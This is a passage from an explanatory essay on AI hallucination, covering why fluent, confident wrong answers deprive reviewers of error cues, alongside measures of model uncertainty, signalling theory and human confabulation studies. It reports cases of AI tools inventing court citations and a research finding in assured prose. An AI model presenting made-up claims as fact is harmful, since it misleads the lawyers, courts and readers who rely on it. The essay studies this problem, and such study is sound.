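# Fluent, Confident Wrong Answers from AI and the Loss of Error Cues

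## How people signal doubt, and what an AI answer leaves out

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to draft legal briefs, summarise research and look up medical advice. Much of what the models write is right, but they sometimes present false or unfounded statements as fact. These statements are usually called *hallucinations*, though some researchers prefer *confabulation*, an older word for an account that someone makes up without meaning to deceive.

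Hallucinations tend to read well, which makes them hard to catch. People who are unsure often hesitate, hedge or contradict an earlier answer, and a reviewer can use these signs to decide what to check. An *error cue* is any feature of an answer, or of its delivery, that is more common when the answer is wrong. Language models tend to write wrong answers in the same assured prose as right ones, which may leave a reviewer with no error cues.

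A Delaware court encountered an example in January 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers in a dispute over legal fees had used a generative AI tool to revise a brief, and five days after they filed it, their opponents told the court that it contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge, Will (2026), recounts that counsel admitted they had not verified the citations, and that they filed a corrected version the next day. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. It still cited a real 2002 decision for the idea that "fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". Will found no such idea in the decision, which is about spending company money for personal benefit.

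According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and a junior attorney and a paralegal were responsible for checking the citations before he filed. The court later ordered him to pay $2,500. The sentence about fiduciaries sounds like law, and even includes a careful "almost always" that a judge might write. Someone had to open the case to find out that the sentence was wrong.

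### The signs people give

People who don't know something show it in several ways. They pause before the part they're unsure of. They use *hedges*, words that mark doubt, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". They give less detail, such as "a few years ago" instead of a date. Their account changes when a colleague asks again. In a written report, clear writing becomes vague, usually where the author hadn't read enough about the subject. Some people ask for more time.

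Supervising doctors use such signs to decide how far to trust a trainee. For *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (2008), Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues observed 88 members of hospital teaching teams for 216 hours, then held 36 long interviews based on video scenes. Supervisors considered trainees' knowledge and skill, awareness of their own limits, truthfulness and conscientiousness, and they treated trainees' language as evidence. According to the research review *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a gap or inconsistency in a trainee's case presentation prompts the supervisor to ask probing questions. The trainers in *Insight in the development of the mutual trust relationship* also paid attention to whether trainees asked for help at the right moments.

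Some of these signs work only for a supervisor who knows what to expect of the person. In *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, one supervisor describes hesitating to trust a fourth-year resident after he asked a question fit for a second-year. Supervisors in the same study also counted over-confidence as a warning sign, so a smooth delivery can itself raise doubt in someone who has a sense of how much the speaker should know. All of this research shows that supervisors use the signs, but finding out how well the signs predict mistakes would take measurement rather than interviews.

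*AS 2810*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, requires auditors to corroborate management's explanation of any significant unusual transaction. If the explanation seems implausible, imprecise, not detailed enough to be useful or inconsistent with other evidence, the auditor must carry out further procedures. An editor with a long draft and little time does much the same thing informally, first checking the paragraph where the writing style changes.

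### What a cue is worth

Suppose an author gives a reviewer 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong, and hedges 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. That makes 15 hedged answers, 6 wrong and 9 right. A reviewer with time to check 15 answers would find 6 errors by checking the hedged ones, but only 1.5 on average by picking at random.

Without the hedges, the same 10 answers are wrong, but 15 checks find only 1.5 of them on average. The reviewer would have to make 60 checks to expect to find 6, four times as many as with the hedges, even though the author is just as accurate.

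The useful thing in the first case was the distance between 60% and 10%. Write N for the number of answers, p for the share that are wrong, w for the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge and r for the share of right answers that do. Checking every hedged answer finds N × p × w errors. The number of hedged answers is N × (p × w + (1 − p) × r), and checking that many at random finds p times as many errors. Subtract the second figure from the first, and the gain from following the hedges is

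N × p × (1 − p) × (w − r)

With the numbers above, that is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 4.5, which is the 6 errors less the 1.5. For a given set of answers, the gain depends only on the difference between the two hedging rates. If w and r are equal, the gain is zero however often the author hedges, so hedging everything helps no more than hedging nothing. An author who hedges more often when right than when wrong will steer the reviewer away from the errors.

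Many chatbots carry a standing notice that AI may make mistakes. By the same calculation, this notice can't help a reviewer choose which answers to check, because it appears under every answer and so w and r are both 100%. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on hallucination as a form of misinformation, notes that the effect of such notices on public trust is unknown.

Even with a good cue, a reviewer who checks only the hedged answers will miss four of the ten errors in the example, because those four carry no hedge.

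### How a language model writes an answer

Shao puts hallucination down to the way models work, which is to predict the next likely word from statistical patterns in the text they learned from. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. Software cuts the question into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model as numbers.
2. The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, a probability that this token comes next. The *token probability* of a word or word-piece in the finished answer is the probability the model gave it at this step.
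3. The software picks one token. Usually it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A setting known as temperature controls how much of a chance the less likely tokens get, and at zero the software always takes the likeliest.
4. The software adds that token to the text and goes back to step 2, until the model produces a marker for the end of the answer.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, a program works through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In the next stage, *post-training*, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant, often by having people rate its answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. Post-training changes tone as well as content, so it is one possible cause of the assured manner. Many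 current systems also search the web or write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Shao accepts that search improves accuracy but expects hallucinations to persist as long as models rely on next-token prediction.

Suppose a model is answering a question about the year of a minor treaty and has written "The two sides signed the treaty in". If a year is one token, the model might give 1648 a probability of 0.40, 1658 a probability of 0.25 and 1668 a probability of 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens. It samples from these and happens to pick 1658. The reader sees "The two sides signed the treaty in 1658", and would have seen the same sentence if the probability had been 0.99. The model then continues from 1658 as it would from any other text, perhaps with a clause about the ambassadors. The probabilities showed how uncertain the year was, but the answer doesn't include them.

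A language model can learn to write fluently about a subject without reliably learning the facts, because its training text contains many more examples of common phrasing than of any one obscure fact. Nearly every page of history shows how to put a date in a sentence, but the date of a minor treaty may appear on three pages, or on none. A model that has barely learned that date can still write a complete sentence that gives one.

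In a human author's writing, vagueness is a warning sign and an exact number is mildly reassuring, because people seldom have one to hand unless they looked it up. A model can produce an exact number with no source behind it. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026) recounts how, in April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper and read that it proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poetry workshops on environmental change and did not measure memory. Illingworth caught the mistake only because the paper was Illingworth's own, and remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked.

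### Getting the doubt back out

Researchers can sometimes recover a model's probabilities even when its answer doesn't show them. They often call these probabilities the model's confidence or doubt, terms that here refer to a measurement and don't imply feeling. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured them in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they took the token probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to one. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". In the paper's example of the first method, the model gives 0.46 to answer C, but the right answer is A. The researchers then prompt the model to write an explanation for C. A reader who sees only the question and the explanation puts the chance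 that C is right at 0.95.

Other methods need no access to the probabilities. *Sampling disagreement* is how much a model's answers differ when someone asks it the same question several times. Counting different wordings would exaggerate it, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. *Semantic entropy* measures sampling disagreement after grouping the answers by meaning. It takes the share of answers in each group, multiplies each share by its own logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Ten answers that all mean the same thing score 0. Ten that split five, three and two among three meanings score about 1.5, with logarithms to base 2. Ten answers that all make the same mistake also score 0, so methods based on disagreement can't detect a consistent mistake.

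A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Verbalised confidence* is the confidence a model gives in words or as a percentage. A model may also decline to answer or respond "I don't know", which is called *abstention*.

How useful such a number is depends on two properties that people easily confuse. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a source is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence, or a reader's judgment, separates right answers from wrong ones.

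A source can be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers, or the reverse. A source that answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and gives 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the 30 wrong answers from the 70 right ones. Another source also gets 70 right, but gives 99% confidence on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one. Its calibration is very poor, since its confidence averages about 96% and none of its 90% answers are right. But its discrimination is perfect, so a reviewer who starts with the 90% answers will find all 30 errors in 30 checks.

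Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It runs from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for perfect sorting. The source that always says 70% scores 0.5, and the one that says 99% or 90% scores 1. The author who hedged 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones scores 0.75, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates.

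Discrimination matters more to a reviewer who is short of time and has to decide which answers to check first. Calibration matters to someone who has to act on an answer without checking it, and who needs answers given with 70% confidence to be right 70% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues use both ideas to compare readers with models. Their *calibration gap* is the difference between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. Their *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well readers' confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. A wide discrimination gap in the model's favour would mean that there is a usable cue the reader isn't getting.

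### What readers add

Two habits of readers could make a fluent error worse than one that is merely unmarked. *Processing fluency* is how easy a text feels to read, and the *fluency heuristic* is the habit of treating what is easy to read as more likely to be true. (Psychologists also use that name for a narrower rule about how quickly something comes to mind.) The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of treating a confident speaker as knowledgeable. If both habits are strong, polished prose pushes readers towards accepting an error as well as failing to warn them of it. Shao thinks fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone could have this effect on people who read hallucinations, but says the idea still needs testing.

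Court cases provide plenty of examples of *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, but they can't settle whether the AI's tone caused it. In the case covered by The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a defence lawyer gave ChatGPT a transcript and other case materials, expected "a bulletproof summary", and filed a brief with testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The tone may have persuaded him, but he may equally have been in a hurry or, as he told Reuters, not have understood how far these systems can invent things. The cause is also unclear in the Delaware brief, because the lawyer who signed it had not personally checked the authorities.

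### Four views and what divides them

Some people argue that AI has removed warning signs, because reviewers used to find errors partly by noticing where other people expressed doubt, and AI prose lacks those signals. Others argue that little has been lost, because human experts also make things up fluently and confidently. People who build measurement tools tend to think that a model's uncertainty can be measured and that developers should show it to readers. Some also say that reviewers should never have relied on tone and should check claims against the sources however they sound.

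Much of this disagreement is about facts. If human hesitation predicts error badly, w and r were never far apart, and AI has taken away less than it seems. If a model's tone follows its accuracy to some degree, reviewers can still use tone as a cue. It also matters whether ease of reading makes people accept wrong answers, and how often people now notice wrong AI answers. The case for displaying a model's doubt holds only if the measurements distinguish right answers from wrong ones and people who see them catch more errors than people who don't. Better models may shrink the problem by making fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to find, and reviewers who seldom find one may stop looking.

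## The view that AI removes the warning signs reviewers rely on

Writing well about a subject used to take time and some knowledge of it, so readers could learn something about an author from the prose. People who hold this view think AI has ended that. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue this from costly signalling theory, which holds that people can trust a signal only if it is too hard to fake. Generative AI makes polished writing almost effortless, so polish no longer indicates who knows the subject.

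### Why polish used to mean something

The economist Michael Spence published the classic model of costly signalling in 1973. Suppose half of a publisher's authors know their subject and half don't. A polished chapter takes a knowledgeable author 2 days to write and an ignorant one 8, because he has to learn enough to sound right. Acceptance is worth 5 days of work to either of them, so the knowledgeable author gains 3 days by polishing, while the ignorant one would lose 3 and doesn't bother. An editor who accepts the polished chapters and rejects the rough ones is right every time without checking a single fact. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*, meaning that the two kinds of author act differently and nobody would gain by changing what they do. It holds for any reward worth between 2 and 8 days of work.

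If polishing a chapter takes no effort, both kinds of author will do it, which economists call a *pooling equilibrium*. A polished chapter now has only a 50% chance of being sound. Suppose a sound chapter is worth 4 to the editor and an unsound one is worth −6. Accepting every polished chapter used to gain the editor 4 per chapter, and now it loses 1 on average. An editor who notices will stop relying on polish, and good authors will no longer be able to use it to show that they are good. An editor who doesn't notice will keep losing, which Zhang and colleagues call the *fluency trap*, where readers go on trusting smooth text as if it still took effort to write.

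So far, this argument only explains how reviewers can tell authors apart, but a reviewer with one document wants to know which passage is wrong. The argument also applies to passages if some take more effort to polish than others. An author who has read widely on one topic and barely at all on another can easily write a clear paragraph about the first, but has to work to make a paragraph about the second as clear. Many authors don't do that work, so the second paragraph comes out vague. AI can make both paragraphs clear without the author's extra effort.

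### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this change in *Making Talk Cheap*, which studies Freelancer.com, a site where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin explains in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer may receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

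The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the specific job. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250.

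Before ChatGPT's release, employers had good reason to care how well a proposal was tailored to the job. Freelancers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better, and each extra point on the tailoring scale was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. After the release, the score no longer predicted the rating. By spring 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15 to employers. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the AI-written proposals that took longer tended to score lower.

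Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market, then removed the written signal completely to estimate what its loss could do. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, because employers in the real market still gave some weight to the proposals.

Even before ChatGPT, however, Galdin and Silbert found no evidence that employers would pay for the more general qualities they scored, such as correct English and a professional tone. A freelancer could write one good letter and paste it into every application, so polish already took little effort. Employers paid for evidence that the applicant had read the job post. The closest equivalent to that evidence in an AI answer is probably specific detail, such as the invented 27% in the summary of Illingworth's paper.

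Experiments point to a smaller loss. Columbia Business School reports that generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4–9% in tests that Bo Cowgill and colleagues ran with real candidates and evaluators.

### Scientific manuscripts

Referees of scientific papers have also used writing as a rough guide to quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. They looked for AI help by comparing the wording of abstracts with that of abstracts they had asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite. They then calculated how complex the writing was:

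complexity = 1.015 × words per sentence + 84.6 × syllables per word − 206.835

For preprints posted from 2023 on, the researchers checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference, and again when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

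Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that writing style is quickly becoming uninformative. That is true for a referee who doesn't know which authors used AI. Complicated prose tends to go with stronger work in papers written without AI and with weaker work in AI-assisted papers, so the two tendencies work against each other when the papers are mixed together. A referee who did know could still use style by being more suspicious of complicated prose in the AI-assisted papers.

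The study can't show that AI caused the reversal. Authors who took up AI early may have differed from other authors, and the detection method misses people who edit the AI's text heavily. The study also measured long words and long sentences, which make a text harder to read, so it doesn't directly test smooth prose. Still, it suggests that a surface feature can lose its old meaning within about eighteen months of a new tool's release.

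### Other ways of deciding what to believe

Readers can judge a source by more than its polish. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus examines five strategies people use to judge an unfamiliar source and argues that all of them work badly on a chatbot.

The first is to ask whether the source is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of how people talk but no separate model of what they are talking about. A language model trained on chess games and conversations about chess might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer.

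Readers also consider whether the author writes like an expert. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to pick up the language of a field along with its content. Magnus says that chatbots "break this typical correlation", since they can produce the language of any field whether or not the content is right. This is close to the signalling argument, but it depends on how people learn rather than on how much effort writing takes.

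Another strategy, asking whether the claim itself is plausible, still works for rejecting nonsense. ChatGPT told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously wrong because neither Popper nor Lewis appears in the name. But a plausible claim deserves belief only if someone is sincerely asserting it, and Magnus argues that a chatbot doesn't distinguish an assertion from a guess.

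A reader can also test a source on a familiar topic and, if it does well, trust it on unfamiliar ones. Magnus calls this calibration, though he doesn't mean anything to do with stated confidence. This works with a human expert because it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. ChatGPT, however, gave Magnus a good account of inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and then often gave terrible answers about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which is closely related but appears in only a handful of papers.

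The last strategy is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks asking the same chatbot again, or a different one, adds little. Consulting traditional sources does help, but it leaves little reason to use the chatbot.

Magnus doesn't claim to have proved that nobody can trust a chatbot, and some of the argument is dated. Its examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. Many systems now search the web and link to pages, so a reader can judge the page's authority instead of the chatbot's. But the page may not support the sentence that links to it, just as the Delaware brief cited a real decision that was irrelevant. Magnus is also too quick to dismiss asking the same question repeatedly, since differing answers can reveal where a chatbot is unreliable. Even with links and repeated questions, style is still not a reliable guide to accuracy.

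Magnus also says that a chatbot's draft, unlike an author's own rough draft, doesn't make clear which parts report facts and which parts speculate, so someone editing it has to either believe it or check it.

### Plausibility in place of judgment

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a broader complaint about what they call *epistemia*, the condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". This means that an answer sounds right and nobody has checked whether it is. A search engine returns a list of documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer without showing where the sources disagree.

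According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, people monitor their own uncertainty, which prompts them to check a fact or hold back an opinion. They argue that language models have no such monitor, so when a model writes "I'm not sure", it isn't reporting an inner state. If that is right, even the hedges in an AI answer can't be trusted as error cues. But the claim that models have no internal sign of uncertainty is too strong, since Steyvers and colleagues extracted a usable one from the models' probabilities.

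Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that epistemia persists when the answers are accurate, and that it gets more dangerous as models improve, because people more easily mistake fluency for reliability when a model is more persuasive. Their claim goes well beyond the loss of error cues, because it would apply even to a reviewer whose AI tool never made a mistake and who therefore needed no error cues.

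The term comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, PNAS, 2025). The study had six language models and a group of people judge the credibility of news outlets, and compared the results with experts' ratings. An earlier version, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), gives detailed figures for three models. Each model was given the text of 2,302 news homepages and asked to label each outlet reliable or unreliable, without a definition of either word, and to give keywords explaining its choice. The models correctly labeled between 85% and 97% of the outlets that the rating company NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini labeled a third of those unreliable. All three models were more likely to mislabel a reliable outlet if it leaned right.

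Loru and colleagues infer from the keywords and the pattern of mistakes that the models may rely on word associations instead of reasoning about journalistic standards. Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* describes a further experiment in which people and models gathered their own information before deciding. The models relied on wording associated with an outlet's reputation or ideology, and the people used rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria. Those criteria make the people's judgment look less like the careful evaluation that epistemia is supposed to replace.

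The study, which looked at how models judge news sites, offers some support for the idea that a model can reach the same verdict as an expert by a different method. It didn't test whether people who read AI answers stop judging for themselves, which is the question that matters to a reviewer.

*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts that the danger is real but argues that it arises when AI text is separated from the human interpretation and checking that could give it authority. On that reading, an AI draft that a serious fact-checking department has reviewed deserves much more trust than the same draft pasted straight into an email.

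### The objection that bluffers always had cheap polish

Con artists, salespeople and some professors have always been able to talk fluently about things they didn't understand. Magnus concedes that some people pick up a field's way of talking without its content. If fluency always came easily to the people most likely to abuse it, AI may not have changed much.

People who hold the view can reply first that bluffers were rare. Suppose 5 of the publisher's 50 ignorant authors are bluffers who can polish a chapter in a day. Of 100 chapters, the editor now receives 55 polished ones, and 50 of those (91%) are sound. Accepting all the polished ones earns an average of 3.1 per chapter instead of 4, so polish is still a good guide. When everyone has free polish, only 50% of polished chapters are sound, and the editor again loses 1 per chapter. The volume of work has also grown. Kusumegi and colleagues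 found that after authors took up AI, they posted between 36% and 60% more preprints than similar authors who didn't, depending on the repository. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT's release, though AI may not account for all of that.

The second reply is that a chatbot is fluent on more subjects than a human bluffer. A human bluffer usually has one or two subjects, and a few questions outside them will often expose the act. A chatbot writes equally smoothly about tax law and kidney disease, so changing the subject doesn't help. This reply works best for long conversations, because in a single answer on one subject, a chatbot and a practised bluffer look much the same.

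The third reply is that people have reputations to protect. An expert who is often found to be wrong loses clients, but as Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out, a mistake has no consequences for the model. The company that sells the model does have a reputation, but that reputation rests on millions of answers, so one wrong answer hardly affects it.

This third reply is weaker than the other two because a person is often accountable for the AI's text. The lawyer who signed the Delaware brief had to pay a fine and was named in the court's opinion. Readers can also turn to reputation when the writing no longer helps them judge. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com's introduction of its AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, even for letters that freelancers had written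 without the tool. The correlation between replies and freelancers' reputation scores rose by 22%, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in the number of jobs completed. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI gave more credit to good letters that people had written themselves.

Reputation is a limited substitute, however. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything an employer can see about a freelancer apart from the application, including past ratings, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to get hired, and a good reputation doesn't help a reviewer find a wrong sentence in a long report.

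The reply about numbers is the strongest, but it depends on how common bluffing was before AI. If 40 of the 50 ignorant authors could already bluff, only 56% of the polished chapters would have been sound before AI, and if AI helped the other 10 bluff too, that would fall only to 50%.

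## The view that human experts make things up just as fluently

Some defenders of AI think that people often made things up fluently before chatbots existed, and usually believed what they were saying. Someone who believes an invented account has no reason to look uneasy, as a knowing bluffer might, so a listener may get no more warning of an error than a reader of AI prose does.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's language models, says that AI hallucinations "should be called confabulations". According to *Confabulated memory and AI* (2026), his reason is that the brain rebuilds memories each time instead of fetching them from a file. TeamDay's *Confabulation* gives his example of John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who testified under oath about meetings in the White House. Dean recalled so much detail that some reporters called him a human tape recorder.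 The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with Nixon's secret recordings and found that Dean was right about the cover-up but often wrong about who had said what and when.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in May 2025. BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans* reports that he suspects models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". He was arguing that hallucination won't stop AI from reaching human-level intelligence. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that he also cited internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat people on factual quizzes. Amodei sells the models, but even a neutral quiz would measure only how often people and models make mistakes, not how easy those mistakes are to spot.

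### Patients who fill the gaps

Doctors have long used the word *confabulation* for the false memories reported by some patients with severe memory loss, such as people with Korsakoff's syndrome, which usually follows years of heavy drinking. To check for it, a doctor asks what the patient did yesterday and compares the answer with the hospital's records or the family's account. A patient who hasn't left the ward for a month may describe a morning at the office. Some interviewers also ask what the patient did on a particular date years ago. Almost anyone should reply "I don't know", but confabulating patients often give an answer.

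de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, describe these stories as coherent, sometimes elaborate and typically sincere. One explanation they discuss is that healthy memory includes a checking step, which compares a recollection with other memories and with what the person has already said. If the step fails, the first plausible answer comes out unchecked.

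Michael Gazzaniga found something similar in people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres to treat epilepsy. After the operation, each hemisphere receives only one side of the person's view, and usually only the left can speak. In a test from the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to the right. The patient then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. The shovel matched the snow, which the speaking hemisphere hadn't seen. When asked why, the patient replied without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga called the process that produces such explanations the *interpreter*.

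### Invented reasons in healthy people

People without brain damage also invent reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made famous a study in which researchers posed as consumer surveyors and asked shoppers to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. As *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* recounts, shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one. None of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice.

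Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause, rather than by observing what went on in their minds. An explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. They point out that people asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name can only say that it came to them, but people asked why they like someone are "quite fluent".

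Critics found this theory hard to test, because nobody knew what a true account of a choice would sound like. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, solved part of the problem by asking people to explain choices they had never made. An experimenter showed participants two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the one they chose and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. In the first experiment, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. One person in the follow-up said that the face they had rejected looked kind and reminded them of a good friend. The researchers call the effect *choice blindness*.

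The researchers had expected people to sound less certain, less specific and less emotional about a face they hadn't chosen, but independent raters found no difference on any of the three. In the follow-up, 80 people each judged 15 pairs, and the researchers compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of unnoticed swaps. Word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning showed very few differences. People paused and said "ehh" in both kinds of explanation. In the earlier formula, w and r were close together, so a listener who relied on the hesitations would have gained almost nothing. This is the most direct support for the view from any classic study, because the researchers looked for the error cues themselves.

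A newer paper, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, complicates the result. It reports evidence from behaviour and pupil size that many participants do register the swap, and suggests that people with a weak memory of their choice may accept the wrong face. If so, some participants had doubts they didn't voice, much as a model has token probabilities that the reader doesn't see.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

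None of these people was speaking as an expert. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) came closer in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, which studied *overclaiming*, or claiming to know about things that don't exist. They asked 100 people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and of 15 financial terms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. The researchers had made up three of the terms, including "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the fake terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

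People don't seem to have made these claims to show off, because the pattern persisted when the researchers warned them that some terms were fake. The researchers also made some participants feel more expert by giving them an easy geography quiz, and those participants were more likely than others to claim knowledge of places that don't exist.

These were people who felt like experts, however. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), by the same three researchers, combined 17 studies and compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. People who really knew more overclaimed less, but the effect was modest and was strongest among those who also felt like experts. The concern for a reviewer is therefore someone whose confidence exceeds their knowledge. Overclaiming is also a much smaller act than hallucinating a court case, since participants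 only said how well they knew a term.

In the "Dr Fox" study, published in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to give an hour-long, made-up lecture on game theory in medical education. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on mathematics and human behaviour, and had coached him to deliver contradictions, invented words and non sequiturs with warmth and jokes. The 55 people who heard him live or on film, most of them mental health professionals or educators, rated him favourably, and none of them realised he was a fake. One claimed to have read his publications.

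The experiment shows that professionals can miss fluent nonsense outside their field, but it can't show that experts produce it, because Fox was an actor with a script. The researchers also didn't compare the talk with a sensible one. In a study published in 2014, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to students, who enjoyed it but didn't think they had learned anything.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

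Critics of the term "hallucination" object that it means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model doesn't perceive anything. Several clinicians therefore prefer "confabulation". AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reports a letter from one of them, a psychiatrist. De Boer and colleagues would keep "hallucination" for speech recognition software, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. They wouldn't use either word for a model that repeats a falsehood from its training text, because that model is misinformed.

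Some computer scientists use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, so that asking again may produce a different one. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. This definition excludes a false answer that a model gives every time, even though a patient who tells the same false story every day is confabulating in the medical sense.

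The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater think both words are too generous. They call the output "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they write that Macbeth's normally reliable eyesight has failed when he sees a dagger that isn't there. A chatbot that invents a case hasn't failed in this way, because it was only ever producing humanlike text, so they say it is bullshitting "even when it says true things". They also worry that talk of hallucination makes people treat chatbots as human and shifts blame away from the companies and users responsible.

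Their argument counts against Hinton's comparison, since a confabulating patient is at least trying to remember. It does less to distinguish chatbots from experts, because Frankfurt was describing people. Indifference to truth also doesn't imply a lack of information. A student who bluffs through an exam may know exactly which paragraph is a guess. Hicks and colleagues go further and say there is little reason to think a chatbot's outputs are connected to any internal representation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the signal that Steyvers and colleagues extracted from models' probabilities.

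Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words. They argue that a metaphor helps only if its source is clear and resembles the thing it describes. Researchers still disagree about what confabulation is, and its best-defined form involves seeming to remember one's own past, which a chatbot doesn't have. Pantsar and Fabry object to "bullshit" because even Hicks and colleagues' mildest version assumes a speaker with an agenda. The stronger version requires an intention to mislead, and they reply that describing a chatbot as if it had intentions doesn't give it any.

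Pantsar and Fabry suggest "wrong" or "factually incorrect" instead. Those words avoid mistaken psychological claims, but they cover misspelled names and obvious arithmetic mistakes too, so a reviewer still needs a word for errors that look like facts.

### Do experts invent facts as well as reasons?

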